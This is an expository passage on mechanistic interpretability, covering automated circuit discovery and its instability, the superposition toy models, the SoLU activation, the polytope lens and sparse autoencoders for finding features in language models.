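Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats heads and MLPs as the nodes of a graph and the connections between them as edges. Starting at the output, it patches each edge with activations from an input that doesn't involve the task. If the patch changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. The edges that remain are the circuit.

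In one of Conmy and colleagues' tasks, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This is impressive, but agreement with a handmade circuit is weaker evidence if that circuit is incomplete, as the one for names was. Conmy and colleagues also reported that ACDC isn't robust. On two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, it did badly with one kind of patching and recovered the circuits perfectly with another.

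Published circuits are also becoming a poor test of AI agents, because an agent that appears to discover one may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the name circuit, gives the numbers of particular heads, and credits the circuit to Anthropic.

Patching every edge exactly also takes a lot of compute. Each edge needs two runs per prompt, so 32,000 edges and 1,000 prompts would need 64 million runs. Newer methods instead estimate the effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes. EAP-IG, a popular version, averages this rate over several steps between the two inputs because it may vary between them.

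### Different data, different circuits

A search gives one circuit for one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked how much that circuit would change with other prompts of the same kind. They resampled each dataset 100 times, repeated the search, and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits with 100 edges each, 60 of them shared, score 0.43. They also paraphrased prompts and varied the search settings. They found that circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes, in GPT-2 small and in two versions of a newer model with about a billion parameters.

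Part of the problem is that an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues found that it varied a great deal on the name task, even when they computed the effects exactly instead of estimating them. A threshold then exaggerates small differences. If it is set at 0.50, an edge that scores 0.51 on one sample and 0.49 on the next is included in the first circuit but left out of the second.

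Better methods can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes CEAP, a variant whose circuits change less than EAP-IG's when the data change and are about as faithful. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. But stability is not enough either, because a method could reliably return the same incomplete circuit.

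A model may not have one correct circuit to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the existence of two circuits that both preserve a model's performance but share few edges. Researchers disagree about what such differences mean. *Demystifying Variance* argues that differently worded templates activate distinct circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead describes a "phantom specialization", in which the search picks one of many structurally different circuits that do the same job. Deciding between these views requires testing whether the circuit from one template works on another, because measuring edge overlap can't settle the question.

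Even the test of faithfulness is noisy. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could typically differ by 5.6 percentage points just because the test prompts differed. In one case they could differ by about 122 points. The score in that case compares a circuit with both the full model and an empty circuit, which had done almost as well as the full model.

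These results cast more doubt on lists of edges than on the idea that heads have describable roles. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers and S-inhibition heads in several independent ways, and the newer work does not overturn their findings. But a diagram from a single search is one possible explanation of a behaviour on one set of prompts, so researchers should be slow to call it the model's mechanism.

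### The neurons left out

The name circuit contains no MLP neurons. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the task when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but not when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. The MLPs therefore contribute something essential, which the researchers left for future work to study.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw good reasons to expect progress on these neurons. They form a privileged basis, and each layer has four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. But the group struggled to form hypotheses about most of them. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* records one attempted remedy from June 2022, a different activation function that increased the share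 of neurons matching concepts people understand, though it helps only with models trained with it.

In a February 2023 note, Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the biggest weakness of the 2021 paper and cited new evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic. He and his coauthors had suspected that superposition was the cause, an explanation he had first suggested for a car feature spread across dog detectors.

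## Superposition as the explanation of mixed neurons

It is hard to test whether a network stores more features than it has dimensions when nobody knows what its features are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore invented the features and trained very small networks to store them. As they made the features rarer, the networks began to pack several features into one dimension, and in some of the networks this made neurons polysemantic (mixed). This shows that superposition can cause mixed neurons, but it is much harder to show that it causes the ones in language models.

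### A network that has to compress

The input to the toy network is a list x of n numbers, each of which stands for one feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i, and b is a list of constants (biases) that it adds to the outputs. Training minimizes the squared error

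L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs.

This setup assumes that most features are absent most of the time, that there are more useful features than dimensions, and that some features matter more than others. The first assumption is fairly safe for language. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also considered a network without the ReLU. Its loss behaves roughly like

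Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second grows when features are not at right angles, because each then adds a false signal to the others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. In a linear network, interference always outweighs the benefit of representing more features, so the best such a network can do is store the m most important features and ignore the rest. But a ReLU removes negative values, which makes half of the interference harmless.

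### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the network outputs ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2.

- The input (1, 0) gives h = 1. The values before the ReLU are (1, −1), and the output is (1, 0), which is correct.
- The input (0, 1) gives h = −1, and the output is (0, 1), which is also correct.
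- The input (1, 1) gives h = 0, and the output is (0, 0), so the network loses both features.

Suppose each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other. Both are active only 0.25% of the time, so sharing the dimension rarely causes an error. If the network used W = (1, 0), it would always get feature 1 right but would lose feature 2 the 5% of the time it was active. Averaged over the random values, the squared error is about 0.017 with a dedicated dimension and 0.0008 with a shared one, which is 20 times smaller.

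Sharing helps less often when one feature matters much more than the other. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, then by the same calculation, sharing helps only when each feature is active less than 18% of the time. Above that rate, the damage to feature 1 outweighs the benefit of storing feature 2.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with the importance of the second feature ranging from 0.1 to 10 and with features active between 1% and 100% of the time. The network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions, depending on both settings. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, and the group called them phase changes.

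Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, among others, replicated the basic results, so a software bug is an unlikely explanation. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found that part of the boundary is gradual. He also found another solution, in which both weights are near 0.71 and the network stores a blend of the two features. When the features are equally important, this blend does better than (1, −1) once each is active more than about 57% of the time. Redwood found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions. The exact conditions for superposition evidently depend on details of the network, even in the simplest case.

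### Five features in two dimensions

With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the network's solution changed as the features became rarer. When all the features were usually active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

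In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at 1, the values before the ReLU are about (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The ReLU removes the negative values but leaves 0.31 on each of the two neighbours. A bias of −0.45 would remove these as well, and slightly longer vectors would bring the first feature back to 1. But a feature at 0.5 would then come out as 0.28. The slight negative bias in the trained networks is a compromise between these two errors.

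Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 30 dimensions and 400 equally important features. To measure how much space each feature got, they defined its dimensionality as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions, so each scores 2/5. The trained features clustered at such fractions, which also included 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedrons. The researchers thought these shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

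The results for related features are probably more relevant to real networks. When two features never occurred together, the networks tended to store them in opposite directions. This fits the earlier account by Olah and colleagues of a car feature spread over dog detectors, which depended on cars and dogs rarely appearing together. When two features always occurred together, the networks stored them at right angles if they had room, side by side if they didn't, and as a single blend if space was very short. The results also mean that different networks might mix the same features, so finding the same odd mixture in two networks would not show that it is one natural concept.

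### How many features can fit

Mathematicians had long known that such sharing is possible. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. They also knew from the study of compressed sensing that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements if most of the numbers are zero.

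The theory also limits how far a network can take this. To recover a list of n numbers with at most k that are not zero, one needs a number of measurements on the order of k × log(n/k). If each feature is active with probability p, then k is about p × n, and the hidden layer needs on the order of

m ≈ n × p × log(1/p)

dimensions. So for a given p, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though the number of available directions grows exponentially. Too many features would be active at once. Rarer features raise the limit considerably. Lowering p from 5% to 0.1% allows about 22 times as many features in the same layer.

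Elhage and colleagues treat this as an upper bound. A compressed sensing algorithm can use any amount of computation to recover the list, while the toy network has only one matrix and a ReLU, so it can't do better. The bound doesn't show that training comes close to it, and they caution that the connection between compressed sensing and their model is not entirely straightforward.

### When neurons become polysemantic

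The network so far has no neurons in the strict sense, because nothing distinguishes the axes of its hidden layer, h, from other directions. Asking whether a single coordinate is polysemantic is therefore meaningless. To change this, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which distinguishes the axes because it acts on each coordinate separately. They gave this network ten features and five neurons, trained it 1,000 times at each level of sparsity, and examined the version with the lowest loss.

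| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons store |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
| 20 to 50% | Three neurons store one feature each, and two neurons share three features |
| 12% | One neuron stores one feature, and four neurons share six |
| 5 to 8% | All five neurons share eight features |
| 4% or less | Each of the ten features has its own pair of neurons |

When two neurons share three features, one feature activates both neurons and each of the other two activates a different one. Each neuron therefore responds to two unrelated features, but together the neurons identify all three. When features are sparsest, five neurons can form ten different pairs, enough for each feature to have its own pair.

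This explains how one network can contain both clean and mixed neurons, as InceptionV1 seemed to. The toy model has a weakness, though, because its hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task and only restricts how the network can store features. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks learned to bypass the ReLU whenever possible. With a bias on the hidden layer, for example, the network shifted all its neurons into the positive range, where a ReLU has no effect.

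Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks to compute the absolute value of every feature, a task that requires the ReLU. The obvious solution uses the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When features were common, each neuron worked on a single feature, but when features were rare enough, networks with 40 neurons handled more than 40 features. Elhage and colleagues concluded that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

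Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. In one arrangement, a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and its value is multiplied by ½ for A's output and by 2 for B's output. When A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, so A's output is correctly 1, but B's output gets a false signal of 4. When B is −1, B's output is correctly 1, and A's output gets a false signal of only 0.25. To remove the larger error, another neuron responds to A and pushes B's output far below zero, and the final ReLU sets that output to zero.

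The inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would nearly all contain its main feature, while its weaker activations would have several causes. Researchers had found a similar pattern in real networks, where the number of neurons that look mixed depends heavily on how much of the activation range is examined. This is encouraging for the theory but only suggestive, because a neuron with one meaning and some random noise would look similar.

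### An activation function that makes neurons compete

If superposition causes mixed neurons, a different architecture might discourage it. Three months before the toy models appeared, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried this on language models with up to 50 billion parameters. An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately. Theirs, called SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by its share in a softmax over the layer:

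SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Large values suppress small ones, and a signal on one neuron survives better than a signal spread over many:

- (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0).
- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0).
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

SoLU made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers then followed SoLU with a LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activations, and the models performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

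To measure interpretability, three members of the group judged 60 neurons from each of five ordinary models and their five SoLU counterparts, without knowing which kind of model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it. They counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions, so part of the gain did not come from SoLU itself.

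The group had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they quickly understood many early neurons. Three separate neurons, for example, responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

However, the LayerNorm partly undoes the effect of SoLU. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its features are spread over many neurons, LayerNorm enlarges it again. One of the researchers tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description, and found that weak activations were much more likely not to fit it after the LayerNorm than before. He wasn't blind to the condition, but the group considered the effect too striking to dismiss. Some features had apparently moved into small activations, where they were harder to see but the model still used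 them.

The interpretability score could not detect these hidden features because it was based only on the strongest activations, and the group later became more pessimistic about it for this reason. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least in models designed to have clean strong activations.

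Elhage and colleagues also called the change in performance the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations. In their account, performance fell because SoLU suppressed features spread over several neurons, and recovered because the LayerNorm let them through. I think the evidence is weaker than that. The group had originally added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and improve training, and either effect could also explain the recovery. Even if spread-out features were responsible, they need not have outnumbered the neurons.

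Superposition might also be less useful in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks at a time. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of neurons matters mainly because each one takes computation, so a mixture-of-experts model can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. If inactive neurons took no computation, a designer could split each mixed neuron into several clean ones without adding any. If the theory is right, these models should therefore have less superposition, and researchers can test this outside toy networks.

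### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes polysemanticity, which is an observed property of neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, each along its own direction, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also respond to more than one feature without superposition. In the first section's example of "cat" and "car", both features affect both units, yet a rotation would give each feature its own axis. No rotation can give three features their own axes in two dimensions.

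Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron in a layer can be extremely polysemantic even if the layer has no more features than dimensions. To the argument that this explains real networks, they respond that the activation function encourages features to line up with neurons, so it is unclear why training would mix features if there were room for each one. Superposition would explain the mixing, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons can't give each feature its own neuron.

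Some neurons may be mixed only by accident, because training finds a solution that works, which isn't necessarily the tidiest one. In another comment published with the toy models, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer describe toy networks with enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity. They developed a special method of training and initialization to make these networks monosemantic, and suggest that, at least in some cases, this may not hurt performance.

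A neuron that seems mixed could also represent one concept that people don't recognize. For example, the entropy of a gas goes up when it warms and when it mixes with another gas. Someone who had never heard of entropy would think that a neuron tracking it responded to two unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues admit that they can't completely rule this out even for the cat and car neuron. I agree that it is unlikely there, but whether inputs look unrelated to a person is a poor general test of whether a neuron is mixed.

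The distinction also matters for the remedy, because a rotation is no longer enough under superposition. The researcher needs to find more directions than the layer has dimensions, and there are many more ways to get them wrong.

### The polytope lens

All of these explanations except the one about an unrecognized concept assume that features are directions. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that directions are the wrong unit because they leave out the effects of nonlinearities.

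Black and colleagues' main argument is that if a direction carries the meaning, doubling an activation vector should make the meaning stronger without changing it, but this can fail in a network with ReLUs. Suppose v is the value along some direction, and the next layer has the neurons C = ReLU(v) and D = ReLU(2v − 3). The pair (C, D) is (1, 0) when v is 1, (2, 1) when v is 2, and (4, 5) when v is 4. The direction in the first layer stays the same, but the direction in the next layer changes because D switches on. When Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

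Black and colleagues propose describing a network by the regions in which no neuron switches on or off. Each ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary, and together these boundaries divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Inside one polytope, the network is a linear function plus a constant. A list of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on identifies the polytope. In the example, (C, D) has the code 10 when v is between 0 and 1.5 and the code 11 when v is above 1.5. They report experiments on image classifiers and language models in which groups of polytopes had a single meaning where directions did not, and boundaries were denser between different meanings.

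The polytope description is mathematically correct, and it shows that a direction may have its usual meaning only over a certain range of activations. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody can list them for a real network. Black and colleagues acknowledge that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions and must therefore predict more to justify the added difficulty. They also expect to find interpretable directions within each polytope, and suggest that the theory of directions may need only some changes.

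The scaling argument is also compatible with the version of the theory that Elhage and colleagues defend. They claim that a layer's features combine linearly to form its activation vector, but that the features can be nonlinear functions of the input. Doubling a feature in one layer can therefore produce different features in the next. Their toy networks even depend on thresholds, because the ReLU makes interference tolerable.

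Black and colleagues also show a neuron that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, but it is weak evidence about the InceptionV1 that Olah's group studied. Their copy of the network, according to a footnote, has batch normalization, which the original lacks. Bau and colleagues had found that batch normalization makes AlexNet's units less interpretable. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the polytope paper, later used a sparse autoencoder, a method based on directions, to recover known features from superposition in toy data.

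### From toy networks to real ones

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the presence of both clean and mixed neurons to carry over, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes.

The biggest gap is that the toy model assumes part of what it is supposed to explain. Elhage and colleagues chose to include more features than dimensions, and they trained the network to reconstruct all of them. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so it doesn't have to represent features that don't help with that. They argue that useful features are numerous because language models contain information about people who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. This makes it plausible that models store a huge number of rare facts, but not that each person has a separate direction,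 because a model could also represent a person by combining a smaller number of common features, such as profession and nationality.

The word "feature" is similarly hard to define. In the toy model, a feature is an entry in the input list, so the correct features are known in advance. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They concede that this definition is slightly circular, and it is hard to apply without training the larger network.

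The toy loss may also exaggerate the harm from small errors. It penalizes every false signal, however slight, but later layers in a real network might ignore small ones. The number of features that fit, and the best way to arrange them, could then be quite different.

The theory also makes predictions beyond mixed neurons, including one about the tiny changes to an image that Szegedy and colleagues used to fool AlexNet. When features share dimensions, an attacker can change the network's estimate of an important feature by making small changes to many unrelated ones. In the toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as large as the input. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to apply this to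 real networks, because there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

If real networks do use superposition, reading their weights will be difficult even for someone who knows all the features. In the pentagon, WᵀW has a weight of about 0.31 between neighbouring but unrelated features, which a researcher could mistake for part of a circuit. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such interference weights a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to describing a model's circuits in general.

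Superposition nevertheless became the usual explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, presents it with the toy model's conditions that features are sparse and the network can tolerate some interference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes polysemanticity as a pervasive problem in the best models. By October 2026, researchers were again disputing whether superposition is its main cause. The toy experiments cannot settle that dispute, because it depends on which directions a real network uses. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to try to find those directions in a small transformer.

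## Feature dictionaries and the circuits built from them

If superposition makes neurons hard to interpret, researchers can either train networks that avoid it or take an ordinary network and identify its features afterwards. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time on the first approach. SoLU had only made neurons compete, so they trained models in which just one neuron in a layer was active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

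They explain why with a tiny example. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and a different token follows each. The layer has one neuron, which is either on or off.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

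Training therefore favours mixed neurons for reasons unrelated to superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would give language models fully clean neurons. They turned to the second option, which assumes that an ordinary network has clean features and that researchers can recover them if they stop using neurons as the units of analysis.

### Rebuilding a vector from a few directions

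Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. (The underlying technique, sparse coding, is much older, and others had already applied it to word vectors.) The version that Bricken and colleagues used computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

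Here x is a layer's activation vector, f is the list of feature activations, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector.

- The vector b_d starts out near the middle of the data. The autoencoder subtracts it first and adds it back at the end, so the features only have to describe how x differs from it.
- The matrix W_e, the encoder, has one row per feature and measures how well x matches each of them. The bias b_e sets how good a match has to be before the ReLU lets anything through.
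- The matrix W_d, the decoder, has one column per feature. Column i is the direction that feature i adds to the rebuilt vector, in proportion to its activation. These columns are the feature dictionary.

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by λ, which penalizes using many features at once. Bricken and colleagues keep every column of W_d at length 1, because otherwise doubling a column and halving its activation would halve that feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction.

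Without the penalty, we could learn nothing about the features from a good reconstruction. In a layer of two units, combinations of the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can rebuild every point exactly, whatever features the network stores there.

Now suppose that the word "the" gives such a layer the vector (1, 0), other words in a physics text give (0, 1), and "the" in a physics text gives (1, 1). The dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild (1, 1) from the first two directions, with activations of 1 and 1, or from the third alone, with an activation of 1.41. Both are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 1.41λ for the second, so training prefers the second. An encoder that produces it looks like this:

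| Feature | Encoder row | Bias | Value for (1, 0) | Value for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| physics | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "the" in physics | (1.41, 1.41) | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The encoder row for the "the" feature is (1, −1), although its direction in the dictionary is (1, 0). The −1 keeps this feature from activating when the third feature already accounts for the input. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained autoencoders, where the encoder rows of similar features tilt away from each other.

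Because of superposition, the dictionary needs more directions than the layer has dimensions. There are then always many ways to rebuild a vector, and sparsity is the only basis for choosing between them. No known algorithm finds the sparsest combination quickly in every case, so a sparse autoencoder approximates it with one matrix and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues considered this simplicity an advantage, because a more powerful method might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot use.

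### Changing the penalty

The penalty is supposed to limit how many features are active, but it also makes the active ones too weak. For a single feature with true strength a and estimated strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 comes out as 0.

Three variants from 2024 try to fix this. Let z be the list of values before the ReLU.

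TopK autoencoders, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keep the k largest values in z and set the rest to zero. They need no λ, because k fixes the number of active features. Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), use one part of the encoder to select the active features and another to set their strengths. The penalty applies only to the first part. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues used a JumpReLU, which keeps a value if it exceeds that feature's learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. This count doesn't change smoothly, so training has to use an estimated gradient.

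For z = (0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 1.2), a ReLU keeps all four values. TopK with k = 2 keeps 0.8 and 1.2, and so does a JumpReLU with all its thresholds at 0.5. If the second value falls to 0.2, TopK still keeps two features, but the JumpReLU keeps only one. A JumpReLU can therefore use more features for complicated inputs and fewer for simple ones. All these variants represent an activation vector as a sum of a few directions.

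### Known features first

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, began with synthetic data. They drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions to serve as features, and added a few together to make each data point. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an autoencoder on the sums without showing it the directions.

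For each true direction, they found the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), then averaged these similarities to score the result. They were slightly surprised that the autoencoder recovered almost all the true features. It did so with penalties spanning nearly a factor of ten and dictionaries one to eight times as large as the true set.

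Sharkey and colleagues also found that an autoencoder with too small a penalty can reconstruct its data well and still learn the wrong features. This matters for real networks, because researchers can measure the reconstruction but have no true features to compare with. They suggested some indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contain similar features, because they reasoned that wrong dictionaries can be wrong in many different ways. When they tried the method on a small language model, the results differed so much from those on the invented data that they did not claim to have found the model's features. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports a successful replication of the toy experiment, but also difficulty getting the method to work on real models at that stage.

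### Dictionaries for small language models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) got further with two Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They mainly studied the residual streams, which have 512 dimensions in the 70-million-parameter model and 1,024 in the 410-million-parameter model.

They scored features with an automated method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads five pieces of text that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the feature's activation on ten other pieces, half chosen for high activation and half at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

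The comparison covered 150 features for each method. In the early layers, the learned features scored far higher than single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. Single coordinates scored no better than random directions. So although the outliers that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had traced to the training algorithm make some axes unusual, they apparently don't make those axes meaningful.

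The scores were modest in absolute terms: the first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the best of these as activating on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns, which sounds a lot like a mixed neuron. Dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well per feature as larger ones, so these scores can't show that the model stores more features than dimensions.

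Cunningham and colleagues had better evidence from interventions. They used the name task of Wang and colleagues, in which a model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. After running the larger model on a sentence with a different name, they copied selected features from that run into the original one:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄_i − c_i) d_i

Here c_i and c̄_i are the activations of feature i in the original run and the other run, and d_i is the feature's direction. Changing the model's answer by a given amount took fewer features and smaller changes overall with the sparse dictionary than with principal component analysis. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

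But these dictionaries lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's residual stream in the smaller model with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which is roughly like having to choose among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The method also worked poorly on MLP neurons. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active often enough to score.

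### 512 neurons, 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from these neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. Many features stop responding to any input during training, so the group periodically reset these dead features to fit inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

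One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at its maximum made the model produce Arabic after a list of numbers. No single neuron matches the feature. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and the feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The group also trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

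Bricken and colleagues had chosen this feature because Arabic script is easy to recognize automatically. To find out about typical features, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Unlike the raters in the SoLU work, he saw examples from the whole range of activation, divided into 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum. For each interval, he formed a hypothesis and gave it up to 14 points, based on his confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the feature and the tokens the feature made more likely. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

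This is a much bigger difference than any change to the architecture had produced. But the only rater belonged to the team, and the model was far simpler than any that people use.

Anthropic's language model Claude repeated the comparison on a larger scale. It predicted with 74% accuracy which tokens a feature would make more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. Automated scores like these are questionable evidence about a trained network, because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for networks with random weights.

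Bricken and colleagues also found that using the 4,096 features in place of the MLP layer recovered 79% of the increase in loss caused by removing the layer. If the model's loss were 3.0 normally and 4.0 without the layer, it would be 3.21 with the features. The largest dictionary, trained with the same penalty, recovered 94.5%. Both percentages make the dictionaries look better than they are, because they are measured against removing the whole layer, which is very damaging. The group mentions that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP can do about as well.

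In a replication published with the paper, Neel Nanda studied how the directions learned from another one-layer model were spread across its neurons. Of these directions, 4% were each explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

Larger dictionaries added new topics, but they also often split an old feature into several. One dictionary had more than a hundred features for "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. Hinton and colleagues would call this a local code, whereas a distributed code would combine a feature for "the" with one for physics. Bricken and colleagues considered that their penalty might create such features, as it did in the two-unit example above. But they thought it more likely that the model really uses some of them, because they let it make sharper predictions than it could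 by adding together what tends to follow "the" and what tends to occur in physics.

### Claude and the bridge

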